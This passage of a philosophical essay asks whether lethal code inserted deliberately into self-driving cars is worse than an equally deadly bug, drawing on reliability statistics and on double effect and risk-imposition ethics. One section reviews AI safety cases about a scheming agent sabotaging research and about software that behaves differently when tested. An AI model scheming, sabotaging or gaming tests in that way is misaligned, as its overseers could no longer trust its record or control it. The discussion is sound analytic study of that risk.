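The last row also requires an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A 50 percent chance would require about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before putting them on sale. A 2019 reworking, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, was more pessimistic. It found that a method designed to use prior beliefs cautiously could require 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods it compared.

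The fleet of 100 cars now looks very small. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, called the 400-year figure "just silly" and pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles already exceed every injury figure in the table, which helps explain why its injury record is much more informative than its record on deaths. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in the top row, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes.

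The fleet in the thought experiment has plenty of data. It drives 100 billion miles a year, so it covers 8.8 billion miles in about a month. After a year with 200 deaths, a statistician could estimate with 95 percent confidence that its rate is between about 1.7 and 2.3 deaths per billion miles. More driving would narrow that range, but it would not show that next year's rate will be the same.

### How intention breaks the forecast

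The rate of accidental deaths depends on factors such as the weather, traffic and the quality of the software. These can change, but not as part of a plan to kill people, and engineers can often see the changes. The designer, however, chose the rate of deaths from the inserted code. One death per billion miles may have been the whole plan or only a trial. If the designer can still update the cars, that rate could rise at any time, even if nothing changes on the roads.

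A designer can also make the software behave differently in different settings, as Volkswagen did with software that detected emissions tests. Test miles then no longer represent ordinary miles, and a larger test doesn't solve the problem.

A record that separates deaths by cause would at least help with the accidental ones. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study records that count software failures without distinguishing their types. In one example, a monitor decides whether to let a self-driving car carry out a planned manoeuvre. In 50,000 decisions, it intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. A log that records only "four failures" would look the same if the monitor had missed four dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions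 even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Similarly, the figure "two deaths per billion miles" doesn't show that half of the rate depends on road conditions and half on what somebody intends.

### A second routine and Bayes' rule

The most worrying possibility is that the designer also wrote other harmful routines that have not yet run. An investigator might compare this multiple-routine hypothesis with the single-routine hypothesis, under which the designer wrote only the code already found.

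Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on the odds between them:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there are multiple routines divided by its probability if there is only one. Suppose the investigator starts with a 20 percent probability that there are other routines, which makes the odds 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The fleet then drives another 10 billion miles and kills 20 people, as expected from its past rate.

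| Hypothesis | Expected deaths | Probability of exactly 20 deaths | Likelihood ratio | Probability of other routines afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single routine | 20 | 8.9% | | |
| Other routines, inactive throughout | 20 | 8.9% | 1 | 20% |
| Other routines, killing 1 more person per billion miles | 30 | 1.3% | 0.15 | 3.6% |

The last two rows are versions of the multiple-routine hypothesis, each compared separately with the single-routine hypothesis. The record over 10 billion miles is good evidence against the version in which other routines kill people at a steady rate. If the other routines were inactive throughout, both hypotheses predict the same record, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 0.25 however far the cars drive.

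A similar problem arises without any malice. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) discusses the safety systems of nuclear reactors, among other things. According to the paper, two explanations become more likely as successful tests accumulate. Either the system has no faults, or its test results are perfectly correlated, meaning they all succeed or fail together and a thousand successes are no more informative than one.

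In practice, the likelihood ratio may be slightly below 1. If any other routines had a 1 in 10 chance of running during the year, a quiet year would reduce the investigator's 20 percent to about 18 percent. Evidence can also be weak when both hypotheses involve steady rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares an AI system that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 trials with one that does so once in 2,000. After 520 clean trials, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, so a 20 percent suspicion that the system is the worse one would fall only to about 16 percent.

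Reading the code is much more informative than driving the cars. If a search has a 90 percent chance of finding another routine when one exists, and it finds nothing, the investigator's estimate of the probability that one exists falls from 20 percent to about 2.4 percent. The designer's emails or a confession could also change that estimate, because their contents would likely depend on whether there was another routine.

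The 20 percent figure is invented, and it can't be estimated from data because nobody has a sample of designers who hide lethal code. This is a serious weakness because, when the likelihood ratio is 1, the answer depends entirely on the starting figure. Lorenzo Strigini, a software-reliability researcher whose message Jones was answering, made the related point that in ordinary road testing, confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence people could justify beforehand. In 1993 he and Bev Littlewood had applied similar reasoning to airliners and found that the limited flying done before certification added almost nothing to the case for an accident rate as low as one in a billion hours.

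System B could still be safer than human driving despite this suspicion. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that another routine exists, a 10 percent chance that it would run in the next year if it did, and 5,000 deaths if it ran. This adds 100 expected deaths (0.2 × 0.1 × 5,000), raising the year's forecast from 200 to 300, compared with 1,200 for human drivers. At these probabilities, the other routine would have to kill 50,000 people if it ran to cancel the fleet's advantage, which is more than die on all American roads in a year. The suspicion is therefore a strong reason to search the code, but on these figures it would not by itself justify withdrawing the fleet. Someone who has just discovered that the designer intended to kill people could reasonably assign much higher probabilities, which would change that conclusion.

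System D raises a similar but milder worry. A designer who knowingly leaves in a lethal bug that would cost nothing to fix may have left in others, including some that have not yet caused a crash. A clean record is equally weak evidence against inactive bugs and inactive routines. But a careless designer has no reason to make the bugs more lethal, whereas System B's designer has already shown a willingness to kill. This seems a good reason to expect more harm from System B, even though their records are identical.

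### Safety, security and the placing of failures

Engineers often use intent to distinguish safety, which deals with accidents, from security, which deals with adversaries. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) gives more formal definitions. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, a system is safe if none of its risks is intolerable, judged by the likelihood and severity of harm. Computer security is commonly defined as enforcing a policy about what a system may do. Safety engineers can therefore stop, at least for a while, once the remaining risk is low enough for society to tolerate, but security engineers have no such stopping point against an opponent who adapts.

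System B could have good safety figures and still have a serious security problem, because somebody has secretly made the cars do something their passengers and the public never authorized. Defining security as policy enforcement leaves a gap here, because it matters whose policy the engineers are enforcing. If the designer was an employee acting alone, the routine violates the company's policy. But if the company's owners ordered it, the cars are doing what the owners want, and the owners' security policy would not protect anyone on the road.

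The distinction affects how to read an average. Random failures fall on important and unimportant cases in proportion to how common they are, but an adversary can choose the important ones. Suppose a bank's software handles a million payments and loses 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000. One hundred of the million payments are for $10 million each, and the rest are for $100 each. If the failures are random, the expected loss is about $110,000. If an adversary directs them at the 100 large payments, the bank loses $1 billion. The error rate is the same in both cases, but the loss is about 9,000 times larger in the second.

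A defender of aggregate statistics can rightly reply that the bank should have counted dollars instead of errors. The road figures do count deaths, but even a count of deaths can hide a concentrated loss if the deaths come all at once. Suppose the inserted code kills nobody for nine years and then kills 1,000 people in the tenth. The average over the decade is 100 deaths a year, the same as for the routine in System B. After the nine clean years, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the code's death rate at about 1 per 300 billion miles. The ten-year average is 300 times that limit. The limit was calculated correctly but was wrong because the rule assumes a constant rate.

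Identical software makes this kind of concentration easier. A flaw in a fleet's shared software can affect every car at once, which reliability engineers call common-mode failure, so the fleet's death rate could jump tenfold overnight even if its average had been excellent for years. The human death rate is high, but such a jump is unlikely because drivers make their mistakes separately, a murderous driver usually controls one car, and millions of people could not easily coordinate.

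### Two recent AI safety cases

Researchers who write safety cases for AI systems face the same problem. In a safety case, developers set out step by step their reasons and evidence for thinking a system is safe enough for a particular use. The concern is that the system might scheme, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers don't share.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They outline a training method that could, if several open problems were solved, keep the agent's error rate below a known limit. Because they have no good way to tell where the training would fail or what the effects would be, they assume that every remaining error has the worst possible outcome, rather than that errors are random. They therefore need to show that sabotage would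 take more bad actions than the agent could manage.

For example, an agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 makes about 10 errors. Sabotage that needs 100 coordinated bad actions is then very unlikely to succeed, but the low error rate offers little protection against sabotage that needs only one. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument works only when a few errors cannot do great harm, and that this condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous future systems. System B does not meet it either, because the routine kills someone every time it runs.

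Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, develop a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The probability of unacceptable harm over three months, which includes any death, has to stay below 1 in 10,000. They divide that limit by cause:

| Cause of harm | Limit over three months |
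|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Scheming by the AI agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

Scheming and mistakes get equal limits, so a death caused by scheming counts no more than one caused by a mistake. This is close to aggregate-statistics reasoning, but it uses different evidence. To limit the harm from scheming, Barrett and colleagues specify a capable adversary and require the company's controls to work against it, rather than relying on the agent's past failure rate. They also require new checks whenever the AI model or its permissions change. The numbers have little support, since Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no derivation for the overall target, and much of the evidence for the controls doesn't exist yet. But the structure seems sensible, because it requires different evidence for intended harm without assuming that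 such harm is worse.

### Stipulating a fixed rate

Defenders of the thought experiment can reply by stipulating a constant death rate. Suppose the designer is dead, nobody can change the code, and engineers have checked every line. The routine will kill one person per billion miles for as long as the cars run, and the code contains no other harmful routines. System A and System B then have the same predicted death rate as well as the same safety record.

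The reply is legitimate because a thought experiment can declare that conditions are fixed, although a regulator dealing with a real fleet cannot. Multiplying 100 billion miles by 2 deaths per billion to get 200 deaths a year already assumes something similar. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to predict harmful answers from AI language models, and states that this assumes independent events and fixed conditions. The paper doesn't offer the calculation as a model of systems that adapt or behave adversarially.

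The stipulation must specify the actual death rate, not just the expected number of deaths. One fleet might be certain to kill 200 people a year, while another is certain to kill 190 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 more. Both have an expected toll of 200, but someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophes could prefer the first even if they don't care about anyone's intentions. If System B's figure is only an average of this kind, some of the worry about its designer remains.

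It is also hard to know whether people have accepted the stipulation. In real life, somebody who hides lethal code in a car is likely to be dangerous in other ways, so people may stay suspicious even after the story has ruled out every reason for suspicion. Their immediate sense that System B is worse than System A is therefore weak evidence that intention matters in itself.

Once the rate is fixed, the designer's intention provides no further information about future deaths, so this objection to System B no longer applies. System C still shows that half of the deaths in System B are avoidable, but so are half of those in System D. Anyone who still thinks System B is worse than System D has to show that the intention matters for a reason other than the harm it predicts.

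## Whether the designer's intention makes the act or the system worse

Even if the death rates of Systems B and D are equal and fixed, many people would still think that System B's designer had done something worse. Their view supports a short argument:

1. Releasing System B is worse than releasing System D.
2. The two releases differ only in what the designer intended.
3. So an intention can make an act worse in itself, apart from any harm it causes or predicts.

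The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but each is open to doubt. The two designers differ in conduct as well as in purpose, because System B's designer wrote lethal code and System D's designer left a mistake uncorrected. People who call the release of System B worse may also be condemning the person who released it rather than the release itself.

### Writing lethal code and leaving it in

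Many moral philosophers believe that doing harm takes more justification than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains why this is a separate matter from intention. A driver who runs somebody over without noticing kills without intending to, and someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune intends a death but only allows it. Moving from System B to System D may change both things at once. Two more designers help to separate them:

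| | Wants people to die | Does not want anyone to die |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the lethal code knowingly | System B | Writes it for another purpose, knowing it will kill |
| Finds a lethal bug and leaves it in | Keeps the bug because it kills | System D |

In a 1975 thought experiment by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought that Jones behaves no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Likewise, a designer who keeps an accidental bug because it kills people seems about as bad as one who writes the harmful code. If writing the code makes so little moral difference, the wish for deaths must explain most of the gap between System B and System D.

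Shelly Kagan objected to this kind of inference because it assumes that each factor always adds the same amount to the wrongness of an act. Writing the code might matter a great deal when nobody wants deaths, but hardly at all when the designer already wants people to die. Warren Quinn objected instead that the distinction between doing and allowing concerns how much justification a harm needs, which need not affect how bad an unjustified harm is. For example, the police need less justification than other people to enter a home, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as anyone else's. Neither System B's designer nor System D's has any justification for the avoidable deaths, so on Quinn's view the two could be equally bad even if one kills people and the other lets them die.

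System D's designer may, however, be doing more than letting people die. Philippa Foot held that we do harm when we start a harmful sequence of events or keep one going, and allow harm when we remove an obstacle to it or fail to stop it. A designer who knows about the bug and puts the cars on the road anyway starts the sequence that ends in a crash. Quinn would probably also say that the designer does harm. In one of his cases, a passenger could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it continue in order to reach their own destination. Quinn thought the passenger kills that person, because the train is acting as the passenger's agent. System D's cars serve their company in much the same way.

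Jonathan Bennett's account gives the opposite classification. He asked whether most of the things an agent could have done at the time would have led to the harm. Most things a programmer could do would leave the bug in place, so leaving it counts as allowing, whereas very few would involve typing a lethal routine. But Bennett denied that this distinction matters in itself. He thought killing tends to be worse because it is usually easier to avoid, though System D's bug would take no effort to fix.

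The answer may also depend on when the designer finds the bug. If the cars are already running, the designer resembles a woman in another standard example, who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the man who will drink from it. Jason Hanna argues that her silence would be worse than an ordinary failure to help, since she ought to warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. But it would not be as bad as killing someone else. If an unconscious person were blocking the only road, it would be wrong for her to drive over that person to deliver the warning, even if five people were about to drink the tea. System D's designer made an innocent mistake and the woman presumably did not, but the designer's cars will still kill someone unless the designer acts.

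These complications disappear if both designers leave in an identical bug. Suppose each finds it the night before the launch. One can't be bothered to delete it, and the other keeps it hoping it will kill people. Their conduct and their death tolls are the same, so the second premise is true of them. Most people probably still see a difference, but it still has to be shown that the acts differ and not just the people.

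### The doctrine of double effect

The best-known theory on which intention affects the acts themselves is the doctrine of double effect. Philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence while intending only to save their own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional Catholic version, under which someone may cause a serious harm only if four conditions hold:

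1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person doesn't aim at the bad effect, and would avoid it if they could get the good effect without it.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

The usual illustration compares two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrendering, and the other bombs a military target knowing that this will kill the same number of civilians nearby. Under the doctrine, only the second pilot may go ahead. Many modern defenders drop the absolute ban and say only that harm someone intends as a means needs a stronger justification than harm they foresee.

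In *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, Roughley uses a variation on this case to show that the third condition has to be about the agent's plan. A pilot bombs an arms depot and accepts that children in a nearby school will die. The enemy then surrenders, but only because of the children's deaths. If the condition were about actual causes, this unexpected success would make the bombing wrong, even though it would have been permissible if it had achieved nothing.

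Roughley also thinks "merely foreseeing" is a misleading description of what such a pilot does. Someone who drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that a hangover may follow, accepts the hangover as part of a package. System D's designer has likewise chosen a package that includes 100 avoidable deaths a year.

Plausible versions of double effect excuse unintended harm only when people have a good enough reason for acting and have looked for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit they are seeking, to reduce the harm they cause to civilians. System D's designer wouldn't have to give up anything, so releasing the cars with the bug is plainly wrong.

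The doctrine therefore forbids both releases, which limits its use for comparing them. It is mainly a theory about when a benefit can justify a harm, and neither the routine nor the bug has any benefit. A defender could add that breaking a stronger prohibition is a greater wrong, which would make System B's release worse. But Quinn's remark about police break-ins is a reason to doubt this, since the strength of a prohibition doesn't always match how bad it is to break it.

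### Four reasons for writing the code

The doctrine is more useful when designers have different reasons for writing lethal code. Suppose four designers each knowingly write code that kills one person per billion miles. The short seller in the table has bet that the car company's share price will fall.

| Designer | Reason for the code | Place of the deaths in the plan | Result under double effect |
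|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious designer | Wants people to die | The goal | Forbidden |
| Short seller | Needs shocking crashes to push the share price down | A means, or very close to one | Forbidden if the deaths count as a means |
| Data collector | Pauses the cameras briefly so that the car can upload video | A side effect | Depends on the value of the video and on the alternatives |
| Indifferent designer | Copies unsafe code to finish work early | A side effect the designer doesn't mind | Forbidden, because the benefit is trivial |

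Only the malicious designer and the short seller have built System B as originally described, because only their code is meant to cause crashes. The malicious designer is easy to judge because, as McMahan (1994) observes in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, hardly anyone disputes that harming innocent people for its own sake is wrong, so philosophers mostly use the doctrine to compare harm as a means with harm as a side effect.

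That comparison needs a benefit on each side. Suppose the data collector's video helps engineers prevent three deaths for every one the pauses cause. The pauses would still be wrong if the cars could upload the video while parked, but the doctrine of double effect might permit them if there were no safer way to get the video. Now suppose the short seller gives all the profits to a hospital, which saves three people for every one the crashes kill. The ratio is the same, but a defender of the doctrine would demand a much stronger justification from the short seller. Anyone who agrees has a better reason to think intention matters than the original comparison of System B with System D gives, because here intention could decide whether the act is permissible.

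The indifferent designer is a difficult case for the doctrine. This designer doesn't aim at anyone's death, so the doctrine groups them with the data collector, although not caring whether strangers die seems closer to malice. The doctrine forbids the code only because finishing early is such a poor reason for inserting it. This is the right conclusion about the act, but it doesn't explain what is so disturbing about the designer.

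People may also call the indifferent designer's killings intentional because they disapprove of them. Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that disapproval affects such descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the effect with someone who saves a rare wildflower by diverting a runaway trolley into a workman. People who say that this person intended the workman's death, but that someone who diverts the trolley to save five others did not, may be letting their moral verdict shape their description. If people likewise decide first that System B's designer acted terribly and then describe the deaths as intended, the intention can't be what justified their verdict.

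### Separating the crash from the death

The short seller may deny intending anybody's death, because the plan requires only alarming news and would work just as well if doctors revived every victim once the share price had fallen. Bennett made the same point about the pilot who bombs civilians. The pilot only needs them to look dead until their government surrenders. If people intend only what their plans strictly require, then hardly anyone who kills as a means intends a death, and the doctrine rules out almost nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

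Foot suggested treating an effect as intended when it is close enough to what the agent strictly intends, but it is hard to say how close is close enough. McMahan gives the example of someone whose only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower. Followers of Aquinas think that the defender can intend to stop the attacker without intending to kill. But burning someone to death is about as close to stopping them as bombing civilians is to making them look dead. A rule broad enough to count the pilot as intending to kill will probably count the defender as intending it too.

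William FitzPatrick proposes that people who intend one state of affairs also intend whatever it constitutes. If having one's skull crushed by a car constitutes being killed or gravely injured, then a short seller who intends the crushing also intends the death or injury. Nye (2014) raises two objections in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*. First, people intend to wear their clothes each day without intending to wear them out, even if wearing them each day constitutes wearing them out. Second, it seems morally irrelevant whether an intended event constitutes a fatal injury or merely causes one. A routine that crushed its victims wouldn't be worse than one that trapped them in smoke and was equally certain to kill them two days later.

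Quinn tried to avoid the problem by revising the doctrine so that it depends on whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to achieve a purpose through that involvement, rather than on whether the agent intends the harm. He called harm caused this way direct agency, and held that it needs more justification than equally harmful indirect agency. The pilot's bombing is direct agency because the pilot certainly means the bombs to hit the civilians, whatever the plan requires after that. The short seller's plan is also direct agency if it depends on cars hitting people, whether or not the victims have to die.

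Quinn's version is still more lenient toward a slightly different short seller, who needs only wrecked cars. This designer's code steers a car into a wall about once every billion miles, and each time someone happens to be in the way and is killed. The designer's plan doesn't depend on the victims, so their deaths count as indirect agency. Some people will find this distinction sensible, while others will feel that it judges the designer less harshly because of a detail of the share market that makes no difference to anyone on the road.

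McMahan thinks Quinn's definition also covers innocent acts. Summoning someone for jury duty, for example, deliberately involves them in a plan and restricts their liberty. Quinn replied that direct agency is especially objectionable only when the act would violate a right anyway. McMahan answers with two cases in which you ask your wealthy uncle to go out in a storm and roll up your car windows, and lightning kills him. In the first, you ignore the one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike him. In the second, you ask because you want him to die and leave you his money. The request violates no right, so Quinn can't explain what is specially wrong with making it in the hope that he will die.

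Under McMahan's own version, the moral presumption against an act is stronger when the agent intends an effect on someone that is bad for that person, that the agent believes is bad under another description, or that the agent believes is enough to cause serious harm or make it highly probable. Certain facts, such as the victim's consent or guilt, can cancel this stronger presumption. Summoning a juror is acceptable because serving is the juror's duty. The short seller who needs cars to hit people has no such excuse. The malicious designer has none either, even if the chance of hitting any particular pedestrian is tiny, because McMahan counts exposure to a risk as bad in itself, and this designer intends the exposure.

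### Whether intentions affect what people may do

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought theories of this kind direct attention to the wrong thing. In "Self-Defense" (1991), she imagined a pilot asking whether it is permissible to bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. It would be very odd to reply that this depends on what the pilot would intend. The pilot needs to think about the factory, the hospital and the war. Similarly, if a programmer asks whether a piece of code may go into the cars, a colleague will ask what the code does, not what the programmer intends by it.

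T. M. Scanlon developed a similar view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He thought that an agent's reasons can reveal faults in the agent's thinking and change what the act means for other people, but do not usually change whether the act is permissible. If a cyclist dies because somebody wanted a stranger to die, her family has something to resent that it would not have if she had died because somebody was too lazy to fix a bug. But in both cases, the deaths the code will cause are a sufficient reason not to release it.

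On this view, the first premise of the argument about Systems B and D is ambiguous. Releasing System B is worse in the sense that it reflects more badly on the designer or is a greater insult to the victims, but not in the sense that the obligation not to release it was stronger. The case of the two designers who leave in the same bug makes this reading attractive, because both had the same duty to delete it, for the same reason.

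McMahan's uncle cases are a good reply to Thomson and Scanlon. The two cases differ only in the speaker's intention, yet sending the uncle out in the hope of killing him seems much worse. McMahan says that this difference seems "entirely to transform the morality of the action". But a follower of Scanlon could say that the request is permissible in both cases and only the person making it is vile. This reply may be more plausible because the uncle's errand has an innocent purpose, closing the windows, whereas the lethal routine has none.

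McMahan imagines a passer-by who could give first aid to an accident victim at some risk to herself. She may refuse because of the risk, but he thinks it would be especially objectionable to refuse because she wants the victim's organs for two friends. This doesn't mean she has to save the victim, since she could still refuse because of the risk. Similarly, a rule against bombing to kill patients need not stop Thomson's pilot from bombing to destroy the factory. But people can't easily choose their reasons. A pilot who hates the patients may be able to follow the rule only by staying on the ground, even if the raid would save many lives.

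Defenders of double effect can avoid the difficulty by asking whether any acceptable plan would justify the act, whatever the agent is thinking. Bombing the factory would pass this test even if the pilot enjoyed the civilian deaths. The routine in System B would fail because it serves no purpose in any acceptable plan, and System D's bug would fail for the same reason. The revised test therefore ignores the agent's actual intention, as Thomson wanted, but it also removes the difference between Systems B and D.

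Roughley distinguishes this debate about permissibility from one about attributability, or how far a bad result counts against the person who caused it. He argues that double effect fails on both questions. In his view, responsibility for a result depends partly on how probable the agent thought it was, and people can evaluate the agent's attitudes separately. System B's and System D's designers both know that about 100 people a year will die, so the deaths should count against them equally. Any further condemnation of System B's designer would be for wanting those deaths.

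### Nye's argument that there is no difference

Nye goes further and argues that harming someone as a means is never worse in itself than harming them as a side effect. The argument starts from two familiar cases. In Trolley, someone saves five children by diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills a child called Bugsy. In Transplant, a surgeon saves five children by taking Bugsy's organs. In one survey, 90 percent of people accepted the diversion and 92 percent rejected the transplant. Nye turns Trolley into Transplant through eleven small changes and tries to show that none of them matters morally. In one change, a different trolley hits Bugsy. Another replaces the trolleys with bombs, and a later one makes the rescue depend on an enemy crew seeing an explosion at Bugsy's location.

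At each step, Nye compares two ways to save the five. If harming someone in the new way were worse, it should be better to kill two children in the old way than one in the new way. Nye argues that it would be absurd to tell the parents of the two that their children died because the alternative would have used a different trolley. In case the moral difference is spread across all eleven steps, Nye also asks whether any single change would justify an extra 1-in-11 risk of killing a child, or the loss of seven of the child's 77 remaining years.

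The same test applies to lethal code. Suppose a designer can pay for a treatment that will save five people either by selling video, with camera pauses that will kill two pedestrians, or by short selling, with a staged crash that will kill one. If intended harm is worse, the designer should perhaps sell the video. Nye would ask what the designer could say to the second pedestrian's family. The designer could say that the other plan would have used somebody, but that seems a weak excuse for an extra death.

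It sounds a little less silly than an excuse about different trolleys, though. Nye accepts that it can be right to let two people die instead of killing one to save them, so a higher death toll doesn't by itself discredit a moral distinction. The distinction's plausibility depends on whether the reason for accepting the higher toll seems important. Nye argues that complaints about being used are really complaints about deception, which are trivial compared with a complaint about being killed. Many people will think that being killed because one's death is useful is a distinct wrong, and the eleven steps are unlikely to persuade them otherwise. Nye's early changes are much easier to dismiss as irrelevant than the later ones.

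The argument also has little bearing on the malicious designer. In all of Nye's cases, the agent is trying to save lives, and the cases differ in how the killing relates to the rescue. Nye grants that harming someone out of anger or for revenge can lack any justification. So the argument challenges anyone who thinks the charitable short seller is worse than the data collector, but it doesn't show that a wish for deaths is morally irrelevant.

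If Nye is right, people could treat intended and unintended harm alike either by becoming more tolerant of killing as a means or by becoming stricter about killing as a side effect. Nye leans towards the stricter view, which would make System D's avoidable deaths as serious as System B's by raising the standard for System D. But it might also imply that some acts most people accept are wrong, including the original trolley diversion. Thomson eventually decided that a bystander should not divert the trolley, since someone unwilling to sacrifice their own life for the five has no right to sacrifice a stranger's. FitzPatrick replied that no one can be morally required to make such an extreme sacrifice, and that the reasons to limit the damage remain compelling.

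### From the designer to the cars and their users

People who discover the routine may condemn the designer, the act of inserting it, the cars, or anyone who keeps using them. A reason to condemn one of these isn't necessarily a reason to condemn the others.

Nearly everyone in the debate can agree that a malicious designer is a worse person than someone who leaves in a bug through laziness. McMahan disagrees with Thomson and Scanlon about whether inserting the code is also a worse act. It is harder to show that a worse act makes the cars worse too. Suppose one fleet has a lethal routine that was inserted deliberately, and another has the same code as a bug, so that their software is identical. An engineer who examined the cars could not tell the fleets apart, so if one is morally worse, it must be because of its history.

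A car's history does affect how people describe its behavior. A car that crashes because of a bug is malfunctioning, while a car that runs the lethal routine is doing what its designer built it to do. Matthew Hanser has proposed that what a thing was designed to do, its function, helps determine whether a result is accidental. Nye answers that such a function is only a fact about what the maker once intended. If we learned that someone had built the trolleys to run people over, it wouldn't change whether we should divert one. This seems right about machines. People may have good reason to find a murderer's invention repulsive, just as they might not want to wear a murderer's coat, but their revulsion doesn't make the coat dangerous or wearing it a crime.

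A later user has their own intentions. A passenger who takes a System B car to work wants to get there, and the routine doesn't help with that. The passenger benefits from the designer's skill at making cars drive safely, not from the killings. By contrast, someone who bought the short seller's shares to profit from the next crash would be supporting the plan.

A new chief executive might find the routine after the designer has left. The executive never wanted anyone to die, but if they could delete the routine without giving anything up and don't bother, they treat System B just as System D's designer treats the bug. They act very badly even though they don't share the designer's malice. If they keep the routine because they have bet against the company's shares, they have a bad intention of their own.

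### What a regulator should make of intention

David Enoch's "Intending, Foreseeing, and the State" (2007) gives a reason to reject an excuse that a regulator might offer for leaving System B alone. Unlike the chief executive, the regulator could say that it foresaw the deaths but was only trying to keep a safe form of transport on the road, since it didn't write the software and doesn't own the cars. Enoch doubts that the distinction between intended and foreseen harm matters in itself even for individuals, and argues that the case against it is especially strong when the agent is a state. An individual may have some special concern with what they personally aim at, but a government makes policy for everyone and can't disown the consequences it expects by saying it aimed at something else.

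On Enoch's argument, a regulator that could order the routine removed from System B is responsible for the 100 deaths a year it lets continue. It would also be responsible for the deaths that followed if it banned the cars and people went back to driving. It wouldn't intend those deaths either, but it would still have to include them in the comparison, even if its motive was to stop a murderer. If the only choice were between System B and human driving, the argument would remove one possible reason for accepting 1,000 more deaths a year.

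One might object that governments can intend to kill too. A state that secretly ordered the routine would seem far worse than one that set a speed limit knowing it would lead to 100 more deaths a year than a lower limit. But the speed limit is public, voters can change it, and it saves people a great deal of time, while the routine benefits nobody. These differences might explain most of the reaction. A proper test of Enoch's claim would compare the speed limit with secret killings that brought equally large benefits. Many people would probably still object to the killings, but their objection would count against Enoch only if it didn't depend on the secrecy or on fear of what such a government would do next.

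Enoch's argument concerns the state's own intentions, so the state can still consider other people's. A court can punish a designer who killed on purpose more severely than one who was careless. But the agency that oversees the cars has a different job. If it has enough engineers to fix only one fleet this month, it should start with the fleet whose bug kills 150 people a year rather than the one whose inserted routine kills 100.

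## Imposing a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it

An agency that ranks fleets by their death tolls considers a whole year of driving, but people on the road meet one car at a time, and the risk from each car is tiny. On a ten-mile trip, a System B car has a 2 in 100 million chance of killing someone, half of it from the inserted code, compared with 12 in 100 million for a human driver. Almost every trip ends with everybody safe, including the pedestrians who walked past a car whose inserted code might have directed it to hit them. If anyone wronged those pedestrians, it was by exposing them to a risk they never agreed to, because nothing else happened to them.

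### Risks that come to nothing

A near miss can wrong somebody. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, without his noticing. On several plausible accounts Beth has wronged Adam, although whether the risk itself harmed him is a further question. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives a starker case. Someone loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't go off. Smith thinks the shooter has violated the man's rights. No amount of fun could justify pulling the trigger, a bystander could have used force to prevent it, and the state could punish the shooter.

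Other risks seem permissible even when they end badly. In "Imposing Risks", Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She holds that turning on the stove was permissible even though she ought not to have caused the death. Critics doubt that both claims can be true, though few people would say she should have left the stove off.

On every ten-mile trip, System B's routine in effect spins a revolver with 100 million chambers and one bullet, and fires at whoever is nearby. Its purpose is like the gun's, but the chance of a death on any one trip is closer to the stove's.

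### Why people cannot have a right against all risk

A right against any risk of harm from others would be the simplest ground for condemning the routine, but it would also leave people unable to act, because nearly everything they do exposes somebody else to some risk. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the problem of paralysis in their 2012 survey of the literature. Making toast, for example, carries a risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, and the neighbour has no right to forbid it. The obvious alternative is to accept a risk whenever its total benefits are large enough, but that means reasoning from aggregate statistics again.

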